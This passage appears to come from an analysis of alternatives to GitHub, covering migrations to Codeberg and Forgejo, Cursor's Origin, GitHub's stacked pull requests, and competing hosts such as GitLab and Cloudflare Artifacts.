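The Zig programming language project moved from GitHub to Codeberg in November 2025, nine months before Origin appeared. Zig's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) complains about a slow, buggy website, a decline in engineering under Microsoft, and GitHub's relationship with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

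One of Zig's problems was apparently a short script in GitHub's test runner, which jonashietala.se's *From GitHub to Codeberg/Forgejo* (2026) reproduces. The script pauses for a set number of seconds by checking the clock repeatedly until the elapsed time exactly equals the target. If the machine is busy and misses that second, the script runs forever. Checking whether at least the target time had passed would have prevented this.

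In April 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto announced that Ghostty, his program for typing commands to a computer, would leave GitHub. Hashimoto, who also co-founded the software company HashiCorp, was GitHub's 1,299th user. In *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub* (Hashimoto, 2026), he writes that he opened the site almost every day for 18 years. His main complaint was outages.

Keenable's *Most documented repo moves flee GitHub* found 33 moves between code hosts from September 2025 to August 2026, five of them unfinished. Forgejo-based hosts received 21 projects, including 13 that went to Codeberg. Keenable calls this a sample, not a census. Projects that leave on principle are also more likely to write about the move than a company that simply changes supplier.

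The sample provides almost no evidence about demand for Origin, since it ends two weeks after the launch and Origin doesn't accept public projects. But it suggests that many of GitHub's most vocal critics want a host they can run themselves or one run by a nonprofit, so a service owned by SpaceX is unlikely to appeal to them.

Forgejo also makes some parts of a move easier. CodeMirror, a text editor that developers build into websites, planned to move to its own Forgejo server and keep its issue numbers. According to its announcement, the old GitHub pages will remain as an archive, so existing links will still work. People can sign in to the new server with their GitHub accounts, though they have to subscribe again to any issues they were following.

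### GitHub's stacked pull requests

GitHub's most direct answer to Cursor is its preview of stacked pull requests, a feature that teams used to get from Graphite. If the shop's team stacks its gift card feature on GitHub, a map at the top of each pull request shows its place in the stack. The team can merge the whole stack at once or only the database table. If it merges only the table, GitHub automatically moves the other two pull requests onto the updated main branch.

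That automatic step prevents a subtle error. Suppose the first pull request adds a temporary column to the gift card table, and the second removes it. Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which replaces its commits with one new commit. Git then has no record that the second branch already includes the first pull request's work, so it compares the main branch and the second branch with the code from before the feature. That older code had no temporary column, and neither does the second branch, so Git treats the column as a change made only on the main branch and keeps it, without reporting a conflict.

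Origin used to allow merges like this, but Cursor now blocks them because they might restore changes that a pull request had removed. The developer has to move the branch before merging, so GitHub's preview is more convenient here, even though Graphite's founders now work for Cursor.

GitHub's announcement quotes several satisfied users GitHub selected. Andy Merryman, chief technology officer at TED, says AI made developers so productive that their pull requests grew too large to review comfortably, and that stacking helps. Tim Neutkens of Vercel says the team behind Next.js, a popular web framework, had used stacking for months. Vercel was one of Origin's three launch partners, which shows that a partnership does little to commit a company to moving its own code. Next.js couldn't have moved to Origin anyway, because it is a public project.

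GitHub is also trying to offer everything in one place. At Microsoft's Build conference in 2026, it introduced a Copilot desktop app for running several agents at once. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents*, one screen shows a developer's agents, issues and pull requests. Each agent works in its own copy of the branch, so agents can't overwrite each other's files. Microsoft had reportedly reorganized teams in January because it was worried about competition from Cursor and Anthropic. If the app becomes good enough, GitHub's customers can have their agents and code together without moving the code.

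### Other competitors

GitLab already has what Origin lacks, including an issue tracker and its own CI system, and companies can run it on their own servers. Moving its repositories into object storage, as pks-gitlab proposes, would also make it a stronger host for agents. But the proposal isn't a committed design, and GitLab warns readers not to base purchases on it.

Cloudflare's Artifacts is a narrower competitor. Programs can use it to create repositories quickly, perhaps one for every agent session, and to copy an existing project from GitHub as a starting point. Mulroy and colleagues describe no pull requests or review pages, so a team would still need another host for its main code.

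Cloudflare planned to charge Artifacts customers 15 cents per 1,000 operations, such as clones and pushes, after the first 10,000 each month, and 50 cents per gigabyte stored after the first. A company whose agents performed a million operations a month and stored 100 GB would pay about $198 a month, regardless of how many repositories it had. Origin's Premium plan costs $30 a month for one person and includes much more than storage. For a company that only needs to store agents' temporary work, Artifacts could be the better deal.

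Cursor isn't the only company that thinks AI agents create an opening for a new code host. Entire, a startup from former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke, has announced a GitHub alternative designed around agents, according to ITPro.

Self-hosting with Forgejo gives a company the most control over its code, and no outside supplier's outage can stop its developers from pushing. The company then has to handle backups, security updates and failures itself. This suits a team with experienced system administrators, but it may be a poor choice for a small company that wants to spend less time on outages.

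### Would repositories follow daily work?

The best argument for Cursor's strategy is that a team may change its habits before it moves its code. In *Cursor 正式上线代码托管平台 Origin，与 GitHub 全球故障同日引爆 AI 编码竞赛*, an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, 钟 (2026) concedes that almost no team would approve a full move to an early beta. But 钟 argues that if developers prefer reviewing code in Cursor, they will spend their days there, and their teams will eventually move the authoritative copy of their code to Origin.

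The first half of this is plausible. Comments sync in both directions, so one reviewer can switch to Cursor without asking colleagues to do the same. Graphite had already persuaded many engineers to review code outside GitHub's own pages.

But Graphite's customers had to keep their code on GitHub, which shows that teams can move their reviews without moving their repositories. Syncing may even weaken the case for a full move, because a team that can already review code and run agents in Cursor gains little by leaving GitHub, apart from independence from its outages.

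Leaving doesn't get much easier either. After a year of reviewing in Cursor, the company with 300 workflow files would still have all of them on GitHub, along with its issues and audit log. Someone would still have to decide to spend weeks on the move, even if the developers were already used to Cursor.

Cursor could draw more teams to Origin by reserving its best agent features for repositories hosted there. So far it has mostly done the opposite, probably because nearly all of its customers have code on GitHub and would resent losing features. GitHub has some power too, because syncing depends on access it provides.

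New projects are a more promising route because they have nothing to convert, and Cursor already lets users save an agent's work straight to Origin. The market for them is large, though many new repositories are probably throwaways. If the company in the example created 40 repositories a year and started half of them on Origin, a quarter of its repositories would be there after three years, but the code that takes customers' payments would probably still be on GitHub.
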